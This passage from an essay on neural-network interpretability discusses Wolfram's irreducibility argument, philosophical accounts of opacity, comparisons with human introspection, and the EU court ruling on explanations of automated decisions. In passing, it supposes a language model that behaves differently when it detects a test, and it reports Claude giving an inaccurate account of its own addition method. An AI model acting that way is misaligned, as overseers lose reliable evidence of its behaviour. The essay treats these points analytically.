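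Demichelis doubts that anyone can determine what a network refers to. If every wolf in the training photographs stands on snow, a classifier may use the label "wolf" for snow. The warning about names is fair, but in this case people can find out which it means by showing the classifier a wolf on grass.

### Wolfram's irreducible computations

A description can be short and still take enormous work to unpack. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram argued in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) that training selects such processes, and that we therefore can't expect a general account of how a trained system works.

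Wolfram's evidence comes from very simple systems that he studies in place of neural networks. One is a grid of cells in which each position follows one of two rules. A program changes a rule at random and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. With enough changes, the grid can produce a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps, or approximate a simple function. The successful grids look complicated, and Wolfram could see no mechanism in them. He could build an easily understood solution for the 50-step pattern by hand, using the second rule just once, but the random search normally did not find it. He compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the builder can explain the wall's pattern only by saying which stones were there.

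Wolfram's experiments show that training can succeed without producing anything readable. They are weaker evidence that real networks are unreadable. The addition network has a clear mechanism, but it would also look disordered to someone who only plotted its activations. Wolfram's search did not favour simple solutions, whereas weight decay pushed the addition network towards its circular algorithm.

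Irreducibility limits how well people can predict a computation, which is different from how well they can read it. A child can follow the one-line rule in the Collatz conjecture, yet nobody knows a general shortcut for finding how many steps a number takes to reach 1. For example, 26 takes 10 steps, 27 takes 111 and 28 takes 18. If a network's computation were irreducible in this way, people might still be able to say what each part does, but they would have to run the network to learn its output.

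Wolfram allows that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", where simple regularities appear. In a gas, for example, the motion of each molecule is very complicated, but pressure and temperature follow simple laws. He is unsure whether the pockets in neural networks will match anything people care about. The depth map in Stable Diffusion and the last-digit path in Claude are pockets that do, so the disagreement is about how much of a network such pockets cover.

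He also expects that forcing a system to be understandable takes away much of its power. OpenAI's inefficient sparse transformers fit this expectation, but Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 doesn't.

### What philosophers mean by opacity

A prior question in philosophy is what people fail to know when they call a network opaque. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats AI both as something to understand and as a source of knowledge about other things.

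Much of this work builds on what Paul Humphreys wrote about computer simulations before deep learning became common. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) quotes his definition, under which a process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", the ones that bear on whether to believe the result. Boge and Paul Grünke added a stronger category, fundamental opacity, for processes that nobody can know completely.

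Whether a large network is essentially opaque depends largely on which of its elements are relevant. Reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years without a break, so if every weight is relevant, the network is essentially opaque to everyone alive. By the same standard, a two-line program that runs its loop a billion times is also opaque, yet people understand it because they have a short description of what the loop does. In a book chapter on Humphreys's idea, Beisbart (2026) concludes that machine learning is hard to understand partly because of the number of steps and partly because researchers lack informative higher-level descriptions. No law of nature makes such descriptions impossible, and researchers have one for the addition network.

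Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing the algorithm, knowing how the code carries it out, and knowing how the code ran on particular hardware and data. An engineer can have one of these without the others. For example, if a network labels scans as cancerous because of a non-medical marking on the images, the source code would not reveal the mistake, but a careful look at the data might. Creel advises seeking whichever kind of transparency a task needs most.

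Like Stein and Raidl, Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it learns. Not knowing what it learns is the worse problem for scientists, because the network may rely on patterns for which they have no concepts. Humphreys thought such networks could push people out of the centre of science, because the computer, not a person, constructs the representations. Ratti finds this too pessimistic and argues that Humphreys neglects other important parts of the work that scientists still control.

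According to Emily Sullivan, understanding often fails because the link between the model and the world is missing. Doctors can learn from a network that recognises skin cancer, even if they can't read it, because much independent research connects a mole's appearance with cancer. By contrast, we could read every step of the orbit network's strange answers about forces and still learn nothing about gravity, because those answers don't match how planets pull on each other.

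Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is the right goal. People usually want it for other purposes, such as finding errors or preventing discrimination, and there may be more direct ways to achieve those. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives this view some support. As Beisbart notes, it has predicted more than 200 million structures, and comparisons with data suggest that most are highly accurate. This track record seems a good enough reason to believe its next prediction.

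Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend a similar position in a harder case. Astronomers photograph black holes with radio telescopes scattered around the Earth. The coverage has large gaps, so many different images fit the same data, and nobody can travel to a black hole to check which is right. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can still establish that an unreadable network is reliable if other methods give independent checks, and they see little need for interpretable networks where such checks exist.

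Their condition also limits Krishnan's argument. A track record is evidence about situations like those already tested. For a language model that may behave differently when it detects a test, there may be no independent check on its behaviour in the situations that matter most. Reading the network is one of the few ways to get evidence about that behaviour.

### The comparison with human minds

People can't see how their own minds work either, yet we trust doctors and judges. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that critics apply a double standard when they expect more transparency from machines than people can offer.

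The first half of the comparison is sound. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the one on the far right. None of them mentioned its position when they explained their choice. Claude made the same sort of mistake when it described carrying the 1, giving a plausible account of how addition is usually done.

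Outside observers don't necessarily do better. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) prove that explaining cognition by finding its circuits would remain intractable even if researchers overcame the many other obstacles, and that approximate answers are no easier to find. Such theorems apply to brains too, so if they made a system unfit for use, brains would also be unfit.

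Still, people have other grounds for trusting each other. A doctor's mistakes tend to resemble those of other doctors, so colleagues know what to look for, but a network can fail on an image that looks ordinary to a person. Colleagues can also hold a doctor to the reasons she gives. If she says she refused a treatment because of a patient's kidneys, they can ask why she approved it for another patient with the same problem. Her reason can constrain what she does next even if it is a poor report of what happened in her brain. A chatbot's stated reasons constrain it much less, at least until developers can make its behaviour consistent with them.

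Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, change any weight and run the same input a thousand times, but they can do none of this with a human judge. People accept incomplete explanations from each other partly because they have no choice, which is a poor reason to accept them from a network that researchers can inspect.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

Müller argues that a person who asks why a bank refused a loan is asking for a justification, meaning reasons that could make the decision right, as well as its causes. That person may not want to know about circuits. Müller also separates cases by who doesn't know the reasons. Opacity is shallow if the bank could find out the reasons but doesn't share them. In the standard black box case, the bank's experts don't know them either. Opacity is deep if the experts could not possibly find out.

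The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, entitles people to information about automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers have long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely answered that question in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the company that made it had reached its result.

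The Court ruled that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two interests.

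So the Court considered a complete description of the program unhelpful and did not ask for one. Its suggestion is similar to the remedy for misleading importance scores. A company can change someone's income in the data and run the model again, even if the model is a neural network that nobody can read. With the second loan model, the company would tell the applicant that a higher income would have lowered their chances, which would give them good reason to complain.

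This kind of answer tells people what would have changed the decision, but it doesn't justify using income in that way. Someone at the company has to justify it, which is harder if the company doesn't know what its model relies on. The case concerned automated credit scoring, not deep learning as such, and the opacity was largely of the shallow kind. The Court did not have to decide what a company must say if its own experts cannot state the principles its network applies.
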